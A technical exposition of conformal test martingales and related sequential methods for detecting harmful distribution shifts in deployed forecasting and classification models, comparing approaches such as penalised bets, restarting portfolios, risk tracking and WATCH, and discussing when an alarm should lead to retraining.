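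Martinez Gil and colleagues observed this behaviour in their examples. They write that the method detects the transition near an anomaly but then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They count this as a benefit because it produces fewer alarms. That is reasonable if someone acts on the first few alarms. If everyone misses them, W1-ACAS may give no further sign that the sensor is broken until its readings change again.

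## Testing a stream for change with conformal martingales

An operator who wants to learn about a broken sensor, not adapt to it, can test the stream for a loss of exchangeability. While nothing changes, conformal p-values can behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to profit by betting against their randomness. If a gambler who makes such bets gets rich, something has probably changed. A *conformal test martingale* is a record of that gambler's wealth. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman proposed the method in 2003.

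The standard version uses a calibration set that grows. The grid operator ranks each new forecast error among all the errors so far, computes a randomised p-value from the rank, and then adds the error to the calibration set. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, even though they reuse the same data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that today's p-value and tomorrow's are independent if the errors are exchangeable. Tomorrow's p-value depends on how tomorrow's error compares with all the errors up to today, but not on the order in which they arrived. Today's p-value depends on which of those errors came last. Under exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to have come last, whatever happens tomorrow.

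### Betting on p-values

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each p-value, the gambler bets by choosing a function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value p arrives, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by f(p). If the p-values are uniform and independent, the expected wealth after the next bet equals the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a *martingale*. If the expected wealth can stay the same or fall but never rise, the process is a *supermartingale*.

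Two kinds of bet are common:

- The power bet, εp^(ε−1) with ε between 0 and 1, wins when p-values are small.
- The linear bet, 1 + η(p − 0.5) with η between −2 and 2, wins on p-values above 0.5 if η is positive and below 0.5 if η is negative.

With ε = 0.5, the power bet is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row at the start would raise the wealth to 125.

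*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens by luck. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. Stopping early cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 100 were above 1 percent, the expected wealth would be above 0.01 × 100 = 1. An operator who raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

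The choice of bet affects how soon a real change raises an alarm. When the new factory opened, the p-values stayed between 0.1 and 0.3. If they are spread evenly over this range, the wealth takes about 34 days to reach 100 with the bet 0.5/√p and about ten with the linear bet with η = −2. But the linear bet can at most double the wealth each day, so it needs at least seven days even when the p-values are tiny.

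Since the operator does not know what a change will look like, the gambler can divide the wealth among several bets or learn from earlier p-values. Any such strategy is fair if it fixes each bet before the next p-value arrives, using only past p-values and not the raw data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that a gambler who sees the full data has no useful bets, because the only wealth process that is fair under every exchangeable distribution is one that never changes.

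A martingale can also miss a large change. Exchangeability implies uniform p-values, but the reverse is not true. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change after which the p-values remain uniform, so no conformal test martingale can detect it. This happens even though the example's score uses full knowledge of the pre-change distribution.

A conformal martingale that adapts its bets to past p-values can grow when errors are clustered, even if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality does not limit false alarms on such data.

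### Two ways to limit false alarms

The classical alternative to limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is to control the *average run length*, which is the average number of observations until the first false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, describe Vovk's conformal versions of two classical procedures that do this:

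- **CUSUM** divides the current wealth by its lowest value so far and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold γ. In effect, the gambler starts again with a wealth of 1 after every new low.
- **Shiryaev-Roberts** adds up the ratios of the current wealth to all its earlier values, as if a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joined at every observation.

Both have an average run length of at least γ. With γ = 10,000 and hourly data, the operator can expect at least 10,000 hours (about 14 months) of normal operation before a false alarm.

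A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so it cannot also limit the probability of ever raising one to, say, 1 percent. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend limiting that probability when even one false alarm would be unacceptable, and controlling the average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable.

A monitor can also have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. If it has a 50 percent chance of a false alarm in the first hour and otherwise runs for 20,000 hours, its average run length is about 10,000 hours. The detectors that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose prevent this by also limiting the probability of a false alarm in the first m observations to m/γ. With γ = 10,000 and one observation an hour, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 hours is at most 1 percent.

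### Shifted data in the calibration set

A growing calibration set, like a rolling one, takes in data from after a shift, which makes later shifted data look normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this *test-time contamination* in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

Suppose the operator starts with 99 calibration days, and a shift lowers the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.4 when new days are compared only with the old ones. Shifted days compared with one another still average 0.5. After 99 shifted days, half the calibration set comes from the new conditions, and the average p-value has risen to 0.45. After 891, it is 0.49. The evidence is strongest just after the shift, so a monitor that misses it then may never detect it.

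Keeping the calibration set fixed prevents contamination but makes the p-values dependent, as in batch screening, because an unlucky set skews them all in the same direction. With 99 calibration points, the average p-value of normal observations typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. A gambler who learned to exploit this with a linear bet would reach a wealth of 100 after roughly 900 observations, even though the stream had not changed.

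### The penalised bet

Shaer and colleagues solve this problem by charging the gambler for the uncertainty about the calibration set. Apart from a scaling constant, their bet is

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η| × b, where b = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of calibration points, and δ is the user-chosen probability that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky calibration set. The band width b comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration scores below any value is within b of the true probability. The average normal p-value is then within b of 0.5, so the penalty is at least as large as the most the gambler could expect to win from the error.

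With n = 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, the band width is about 0.04, so a shift that lowers the average p-value only from 0.5 to 0.47 is too small for this bet to profit from, however long it lasts. With 100 calibration points, the width is 0.12.

The guarantee is calibration-conditional. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90 percent of calibration sets give a monitor whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. Averaged over all calibration sets, that probability is at most 14.5 percent. An operator who wants to limit the average to 5 percent could use α = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, which widens the band to 0.048 for 1,000 points.

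Shaer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. They scored each photograph by the entropy of an image classifier's predictions. They calibrated on clean photographs, then switched immediately to photographs corrupted at the highest severity. With 500 or more calibration images, the penalised bet detected the corruption sooner than a standard martingale with a growing calibration set. The advantage was larger for blur and weather effects than for digital corruptions, which changed the scores less.

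With 100 calibration images, the penalty could outweigh the benefit of avoiding contamination. On the digital corruptions, the new method missed the shift in 9 of 150 runs and the standard method in 4, even though each stream had 37,500 images.

### Predictive rank martingales

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The 99 calibration errors divide the range of possible errors into 100 gaps, and the first new error is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top gap, above all 99 calibration errors, this suggests that normal errors land there more often than expected. The second new error then has a 2/101 probability of falling into the top gap and a 1/101 probability of falling into each of the others.

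In general, if nothing has changed, the t-th new error falls into a given gap with probability

(1 + number of earlier new errors in that gap) / (n + t).

The proof treats the true probabilities of the gaps as unknown. Before any new errors arrive, every set of n + 1 probabilities that add up to 1 is equally likely. Updating this distribution with the counts so far gives the formula.

The gambler bets on how the next rank will differ from this prediction. The bet is exactly fair, so it needs no penalty, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. This guarantee is marginal rather than conditional on the calibration data.

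Kuang and Xia use an *order* bet to detect ranks that are too high or too low, and a *dispersion* bet to detect too many ranks at the extremes or in the middle. In one simulation, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1 to 1.5 while their centre stayed the same. The order bet, the penalised bet and the standard martingale almost never detected this within 1,000 observations, while the dispersion bet nearly always did. Dividing the wealth equally between the order and dispersion bets allows both kinds of change to be detected, though slightly more slowly.

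They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with similar corruptions. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect the shift in 80 percent of runs.

| Calibration images | Order bet | Standard martingale | Penalised bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These calibration sets are much smaller than the 500 or so points that Shaer and colleagues recommend. With 20 points and δ = 0.1, the band width is 0.27, so the penalty removes most of the signal. In simulations with 1,000 calibration points, the order bet needed only 10 to 23 percent fewer observations than the penalised bet.

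Predictive rank martingales still lose evidence over time. With n calibration points, the expected payoff of a bet shrinks by a factor of about (n + 1)/(n + t) by the t-th observation after a shift, the same rate as with a growing calibration set. With 99 calibration points, it has halved by the 101st shifted observation. If a broken sensor keeps producing errors in the top gap, the formula raises the predicted probability of that gap, because an unlucky calibration set would cause the same pattern.

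Part of this limit is unavoidable because the monitor has only n observations from the old distribution, even if an endless stream reveals the new one perfectly. Kuang and Xia use this to derive an upper bound on power for any method whose marginal false alarm guarantee holds for every distribution. For example, if the scores are normally distributed and their mean shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, no such method with 99 calibration points and α = 0.05 can have more than a 63.5 percent chance of ever detecting the shift.

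A guarantee for every individual calibration set would be even more restrictive. Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor with such a guarantee could never detect a shift with probability above α, because any calibration set could, however improbably, have come from the new distribution. Shaer and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the guarantee fail for a fraction δ of calibration sets.

### Long quiet periods

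Another problem is that the gambler usually loses money while nothing changes. The expected wealth stays at 1, but only because rare lucky streaks bring enormous gains. With the bet 0.5/√p, typical wealth falls by about 18 percent per observation. After 100 quiet days it is around 4 billionths, and reaching 100 takes 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row, compared with three when starting from 1. After 1,000 quiet days, it takes about 123.

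Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of a standard martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period, even when the bet suits the change. Dividing the wealth among several bets does not solve this. In one of their examples, the gambler holds a cautious bet that p-values will fall and a bolder bet that they will rise. The cautious bet loses less during the quiet period, so it ends up with nearly all the remaining wealth. When the p-values rise, most of the wealth is on the bet that they will fall. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts can also have long delays, because they compare total wealth at different times without restoring the original division between the bets.

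Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses by not betting when the absolute value of the learned η is below 0.1. But a higher cutoff delays the reaction to a real shift, and the best cutoff depends on how long the stream will go without a shift, which isn't known in advance.

### The restarting portfolio

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the penalised bet but set aside some money for every possible start time. Their method has five steps:

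1. Divide the initial wealth of 1 into infinitely many shares, one for each observation at which a shift might begin. Later shares are smaller, but they shrink slowly.
2. Keep each share in cash until its start time, so that it loses nothing during the quiet period.
3. From then on, divide it among cash, a penalised bet on high p-values and a penalised bet on low p-values.
4. Choose the division with a *universal portfolio*, an investment rule that Thomas Cover published in 1991. It averages all possible fixed divisions and gives more weight to those that would have earned more since the start time.
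5. Combine all the shares into one bet on the next p-value, and raise an alarm when the resulting wealth reaches 1/α.

The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies unless the calibration set is one of the unlucky ones. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds a new unit of wealth at every observation, so it controls only the average run length.

The same restarts work with the simpler bet 0.5/√p. The share that starts at observation 1,001 is about 1/69,000 of the initial wealth. To reach 100 by itself, it must grow by a factor of 6.9 million, which takes ten p-values of 0.01. The table shows how many such p-values in a row would raise an alarm after quiet periods of different lengths. The numbers for the plain martingale are typical values, and the rest are upper limits.

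| Quiet days before the shift | Plain martingale, threshold 100 | Restarts, threshold 100 | CUSUM, γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 123 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,203 | 12 | 6 |

With restarts, a quiet period ten times as long adds only about two days to the delay. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected delay of their method grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, provided the shift moves the average p-value by more than the penalty. But the constants in their bound are very large. For a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 quiet observations, with 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds 15,000 observations. In their simulations, the method detected 90 percent of such shifts within 72 observations.

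They also prove that detection delay must grow logarithmically for any monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the distributions before and after the shift are known. The monitor has to spread its total false alarm probability of α over an endless stream. For some of the t observations after time t, the false alarm probability can therefore be only about α/t. To raise an alarm there, the monitor's wealth must grow by a factor of about t/α. After a shift, wealth grows at best exponentially, so this takes a time proportional to ln(t/α). CUSUM's delay can stay constant because its design allows a false alarm to occur eventually.

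Liu and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C test with up to 8,000 clean photographs before the corrupted ones. With 8,000 clean photographs and 1,000 calibration images, their method detected the change after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. Across the calibration sizes tested with 8,000 clean photographs, it was 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast. In simulations with 4,000 observations before the change, it was 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast.

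The advantage depends on how long the stream runs before the shift. When a simulated shift came immediately, the methods had similar delays. On ImageNet-C with 1,000 calibration images, the older methods detected a shift after 125 images faster, because they had placed no bets during a warm-up period and so had lost little wealth.

The restarting portfolio has only two settings to tune, α and δ. However, its computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations, and its memory use grows with the square. This is manageable for a year of hourly data, but a service that handles a million requests a day would have to monitor a sample or use a method that needs less time and memory.

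Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use restarts with a growing calibration set and a score learned from the data. They prove that, to leading order, no method can have a shorter detection delay when the change comes late. In one simulation, restarts made detection about 350 times as fast as a plain martingale. The comparison used a power bet with ε = 0.15, which typically loses 65 percent of its wealth with each observation before the change, so a less aggressive bet would probably narrow the gap.

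### Software

The nonconform package includes power martingales, mixtures of bets, and restarts, with alarms based on Ville's inequality, CUSUM, or Shiryaev-Roberts. Hennhöfer and colleagues give example code that combines the bet 0.5/√p with a threshold of 100. They caution elsewhere that Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given the earlier p-values. The code takes its p-values from a fixed calibration set, which does not ensure this, so its users cannot assume that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

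MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, offers a test for models whose labels arrive during deployment. Its *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* demonstrates two betting strategies on artificial data. The *jumper* strategy bets mainly on an excess of small p-values, while the *plug-in* strategy estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets that future ones will follow it. The alarm threshold was 20, which limits the probability of a false alarm to at most 5 percent. The shift in the data came after 1,080 observations.

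| | Jumper | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after an abrupt shift | 66 | 173 |
| Delay after a subtle shift | 192 | 409 |
| Final wealth after 1,680 observations without a shift | 0.000132 | 0.298 |

The jumper was faster both times in this example, although the documentation describes the plug-in strategy as often faster after strong shifts. After the quiet period in the last row, the jumper's wealth would have to grow by a factor of about 150,000 to raise an alarm, compared with 67 for the plug-in strategy. The example has one run of each kind, so it does not establish which strategy is better in general.

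After an alarm, the operator needs to know when the change began to choose data for retraining. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) develops a method for this based on conformal test martingales. Methods for data sets of fixed size do not apply, because the alarm determines where the data end. The operator also needs to know whether the change harms the model's predictions. An ordinary conformal test martingale cannot show this, but the WATCH monitoring system is designed to detect it using weighted p-values.

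## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A conformal test martingale can grow after any change, including one that improves the model's predictions. If a mild year makes demand easier to forecast, the grid operator's errors shrink, the p-values rise, and a martingale that bets on high p-values grows. The errors are no longer exchangeable, but retraining the model would waste money. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue that a monitor should ignore such changes and raise an alarm only when the model has become noticeably worse.

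They also found that conformal martingales can miss harmful changes. In their simulations, a classifier assigned points to two overlapping classes, and only the frequencies of the classes changed. The classifier was optimal when a quarter of the points belonged to class 1. When that share rose to three quarters, its error rate doubled from about 13 to 26 percent. If the stream began after the shift, the martingale did not grow, because the shifted points were exchangeable with one another. If the stream began with 100 points from before the shift, only a small fraction of 50 runs raised an alarm.

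In two other simulations, the share of class 1 rose slowly, from 10 to 45 percent in one and from 50 to 85 percent in the other. Podkopaev and Ramdas classify the first drift as harmless and the second as harmful, but the martingales behaved similarly in both. A likely reason is that a growing calibration set compares each point only with earlier points in the same stream, and the share rose by 35 percentage points in both.

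The comparison somewhat favours the monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose, which had 1,000 labelled points from before the shift, while the martingales started with at most 100. A martingale with the same 1,000 points would probably detect more of the harmful shifts, but it would still react to harmless ones.

### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas track the model's *risk*, which is the expected value of a loss that the operator chooses. The loss must be bounded. For example, it can be 1 when demand falls outside the prediction interval and 0 otherwise. The method has three steps:

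1. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper confidence limit for the original risk.
2. As outcomes arrive, compute a lower confidence limit for the average risk since deployment. This limit has to hold at all times simultaneously, so that the operator can check it every day.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the limits is wrong. If each has at most a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This bound holds however the data drift after deployment, as long as the observations are independent.

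In the simulation, the upper limit on the error rate, calculated from 1,000 labelled points, is about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate of 13 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower confidence limit on the error rate exceeds about 20 percent.

On real images, the method separated harmful corruptions from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 points. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people can still read the moved digits easily. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs and tracked the coverage of prediction sets. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the 5 points they tolerated.

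Averaging over the whole deployment makes the method slow to react after a long good period. Suppose the operator's intervals miss 10 percent of the time for 1,000 days and 30 percent after that. Even if the operator knew the exact risk, the average would take another 334 days to rise above 15 percent. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this delay, but the monitor then controls only the average run length.

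In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) bet directly on the losses to test whether the current risk stays below a fixed limit. With a limit of 10 percent, one possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.9 after a miss and by 0.9 after a hit. If the probability of a miss is at most 10 percent, the expected wealth cannot grow, whatever happened before. The false alarm guarantee therefore needs neither exchangeable nor independent data. If misses become three times as common, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 100 in about 39 days.

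The method adjusts the size of its bets to recent losses and stops betting while their average is below the limit. In one test, the researchers gradually added outliers to a stream of images and monitored many possible thresholds for an outlier detector. Using the latest 50 losses to set its bets, the method detected violations after an average of 349 images and raised no false alarms. A monitor that compared the average of the latest 50 losses with the limit took 77 images, but its false alarm rate was above the intended 10 percent for 71 percent of the thresholds.

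Both methods need outcomes, although Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for late ones.

### Replacing labels with an assumption

A monitor without labels needs an assumption about how changes in the inputs relate to the outcomes. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the class frequencies change, as in the clinic's epidemic. Any change in the distribution of symptoms then means that some diseases have become more or less common, but it does not show whether the model has become less accurate.

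Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They train a second model, the *error estimator*, to predict the size of the main model's error from the input. The estimator can be inaccurate as long as it separates most large errors from small ones.

Suppose the lender's model made large errors on 20 percent of past applicants. The error estimator flagged 15 percent of all past applicants, 12 percent correctly and 3 percent wrongly because their errors were small. This year it flags 25 percent of applicants. If the wrongly flagged ones still make up at most 3 percent of all applicants, the model must be making large errors on at least 22 percent. That is more than the earlier 20 percent, so the lender can conclude that the model has become worse before seeing any new outcomes. The actual test uses confidence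 limits instead of exact percentages. A more powerful version compares the 22 percent with the 12 percent that the estimator correctly flagged before.

In place of labels, the test relies on the assumption that the share of wrongly flagged observations, averaged over the deployment so far, never exceeds its original level. This assumption could fail if the lender's advertising brought in students whom the estimator flags for their short credit histories, even though the main model predicts their repayments well. The lender would then get a false alarm. The test can also miss real harm, such as a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

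Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 shifts in four data sets. Their error estimators explained only roughly 10 to 26 percent of the variation in the errors, but the test still detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. When they put the estimated errors directly into the original test, it detected 67 percent of harmful shifts, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. These results are not directly comparable, because the researchers judged each method against its own version with true errors. By that standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the first method and 1,218 for the second.

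They also trained models to predict incomes in each US state in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. The new test detected 48 percent of harmful shifts, compared with 1 percent for the direct substitution. About 2 percent of the new test's alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, keep the conformal martingale but change its null hypothesis. The new hypothesis is that the relation between input and outcome is the same as before, and that reweighting can correct for any change in the inputs. WATCH runs two martingales:

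- The **input martingale** scores each input by its distance to its nearest neighbour. When its wealth passes a set limit, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate density ratios and keeps updating it as data arrive.
- The **main martingale** uses prediction errors, so it needs outcomes. It starts with ordinary p-values and switches to weighted ones when the input martingale reaches its limit.

If the main martingale grows despite the weights, WATCH raises an alarm. The two martingales together suggest a cause.

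| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No important change |
| High | Low | Covariate shift that the weights correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too large to correct |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An influx of young adults, who are well represented in the old data, would fit the second row. Patients much older than any in the old data would fit the third, and a new microbe that is especially severe in children would fit the fourth. But if the microbe arrived together with the young adults, both martingales might grow, and someone using the table would wrongly conclude that the patients' ages were the whole problem. A diagnosis from the fourth row is also uncertain, since the input martingale may have missed a change in the inputs.

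In a test on data from a US survey of medical expenditure, the mix of people changed after 500 of 3,000 observations. The change was harmless in that coverage of the 90 percent prediction intervals did not fall below target. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not, and WATCH's intervals became narrower. In another test, the researchers brightened some of the photographs in a stream. When they slightly brightened fewer than half, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. When they applied the strongest brightening to 70 percent, both did.

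They also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking on harmful concept shifts. The table shows the average detection delay over 200 runs. The methods in the first two columns limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, while those in the last two are set for an average run length of 20,000.

| Data set | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH with Shiryaev-Roberts | Risk tracking with restarts |
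|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH detected shifts three to five times as fast as risk tracking in the first comparison, but with restarts the difference was small on two of the three data sets. WATCH's weights do not explain its speed, because ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast, with a delay of 114.8 on the medical data. A more likely explanation is that p-values reflect the size of each error, whereas risk tracking recorded only whether the outcome fell outside the interval. Risk tracking also needs an extra set of labelled data to measure the original risk.

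The two methods use different definitions of harm. In the earlier example of a stormier year, a monitor's false alarm rate rose from 5 to 11 percent because its forecasts were worse on stormy days. Risk tracking with a tolerance of 5 points would eventually raise an alarm. WATCH would ideally correct for the weather and not raise one, even though the average forecast had become worse. If demand instead became easier to predict in the same weather, WATCH could raise an alarm because the intervals would be wider than necessary, but risk tracking would not.

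### A correction to the theory behind WATCH

The first four versions of the WATCH paper included a theorem that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. The fifth version corrects the theorem. Prinster and colleagues found the error when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and it also helped them draft a counterexample.

The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third equals the second if the first two differ, and is another fair toss if they match. Each weighted p-value is uniform by itself, but the second carries information about the order of the first two observations, which affects the third p-value. When the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who then bets 1.5 − p can expect a profit of 8.3 percent even though the null hypothesis is true,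 so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

The missing condition is *bag sufficiency*, which allows the next observation to depend on which values have occurred so far, but not on their order. Hourly forecast errors usually violate it, because the next error depends more on the last one than on one from a month ago. WATCH's null hypothesis already assumes independent observations, which satisfy the condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

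The WATCH software also departs from the theory by no longer adding to its calibration set once reweighting starts, which saves computation. The later p-values all share that set, which makes them dependent, so the theorem directly covers only the first of them. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing a new calibration set for every observation, which few operators could do, or assuming that the set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores, which is never exactly true. Estimated weights add further error, so the 1 percent limit on false alarms is only approximate in practice.

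### Vovk's split of the evidence

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, divides the evidence in another way, for classification problems in which the class causes the input, as influenza causes symptoms. Vovk uses *concept shift* in an unusual sense, to mean a change in the inputs that a class produces, such as a new strain of influenza with different symptoms.

Vovk computes two p-values for each observation. The first ranks its score only among observations with the same label, so a change in class frequencies does not affect it. The second replaces each observation's score with the average for its class, which removes differences within a class. If the data are exchangeable and the two p-values use separate random numbers to break ties, all the p-values are independent and uniform. Multiplying the wealth from the two streams therefore gives another valid martingale. If the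 first stream's wealth is 100 and the second's is 1,000, the combined evidence is 100,000, and the operator can see how much came from each kind of shift.

Vovk tested this on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US mail. An ordinary martingale reached more than 10¹⁸. The concept-shift martingale reached about 10¹⁰, and the label-shift martingale ended higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that changes in how often each digit appeared could explain the evidence. A different score gave more evidence of concept shift and less of label shift. The division of evidence between the two therefore depends on the score and does not measure the size of either shift.

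It also does not measure harm. The simulation in which the error rate doubled was a pure label shift, so Vovk's concept-shift martingale would not be expected to grow. Vovk worries more about concept shift because it can invalidate the known error rates for each class. Those rates still hold after a pure label shift, so moving the classifier's decision threshold may be enough to correct for it. In the simulation, the best new threshold would lower the error rate from 26 percent back to 13 percent without retraining.

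### What an alarm should trigger

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) run three conformal martingales and suggest retraining when any of them exceeds a threshold. If each has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is at most 3 percent.

In their test on wine-quality data, the martingales began to rise soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. They grew fastest for the model whose accuracy suffered most. This partly answers Podkopaev and Ramdas's objection, since it suggests a suitable score can make evidence grow faster when the damage is greater. But a martingale's wealth also depends on how long the change has lasted. A mild change that multiplies the wealth by 1.02 a day would raise it to about 400 million after 1,000 days.

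After an alarm, the operator should first check whether a meter is broken, whether the errors have become larger or smaller, and whether the inputs have changed. If a meter is broken, the operator should repair it instead of retraining the model.

Recalibration makes sense if the forecasts are still useful but the typical size of their errors has changed. It usually needs far less new data than retraining. If the relation between input and outcome has changed, the forecasts themselves may be wrong, and recalibration will only widen the intervals enough to contain the errors. The operator then needs to retrain the model on data from after the change. Timans and colleagues monitor many decision thresholds at once for a sign that the model needs updating. When the risk at every threshold has exceeded the limit, changing the threshold can no longer help.

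Abstention can limit the damage while the operator collects new outcomes. The lender could send applicants under 21 to a human reviewer until it has enough outcomes for them. This works when the inputs show which predictions are doubtful. After a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, the lender might have to stop using the model for a whole type of loan.

Retraining also costs money, which an alarm threshold does not reflect. Suppose retraining costs the operator $50,000, and each day on which demand falls outside the interval costs $20,000. Retraining would pay for itself within a year if it prevented three such days, so a rise in the miss rate of less than 1 percentage point would justify it. But with daily data, it would take about 21 years for a rise of 0.7 points from 10 percent to be twice its standard error. The operator may therefore do better to retrain on a schedule and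 use the monitor to catch larger changes in between.

After retraining, the operator needs new calibration scores and has to restart the martingale at a wealth of 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm probability is limited to 1 percent per monitor, the probability of at least one false alarm across ten successive monitors can be almost 10 percent.
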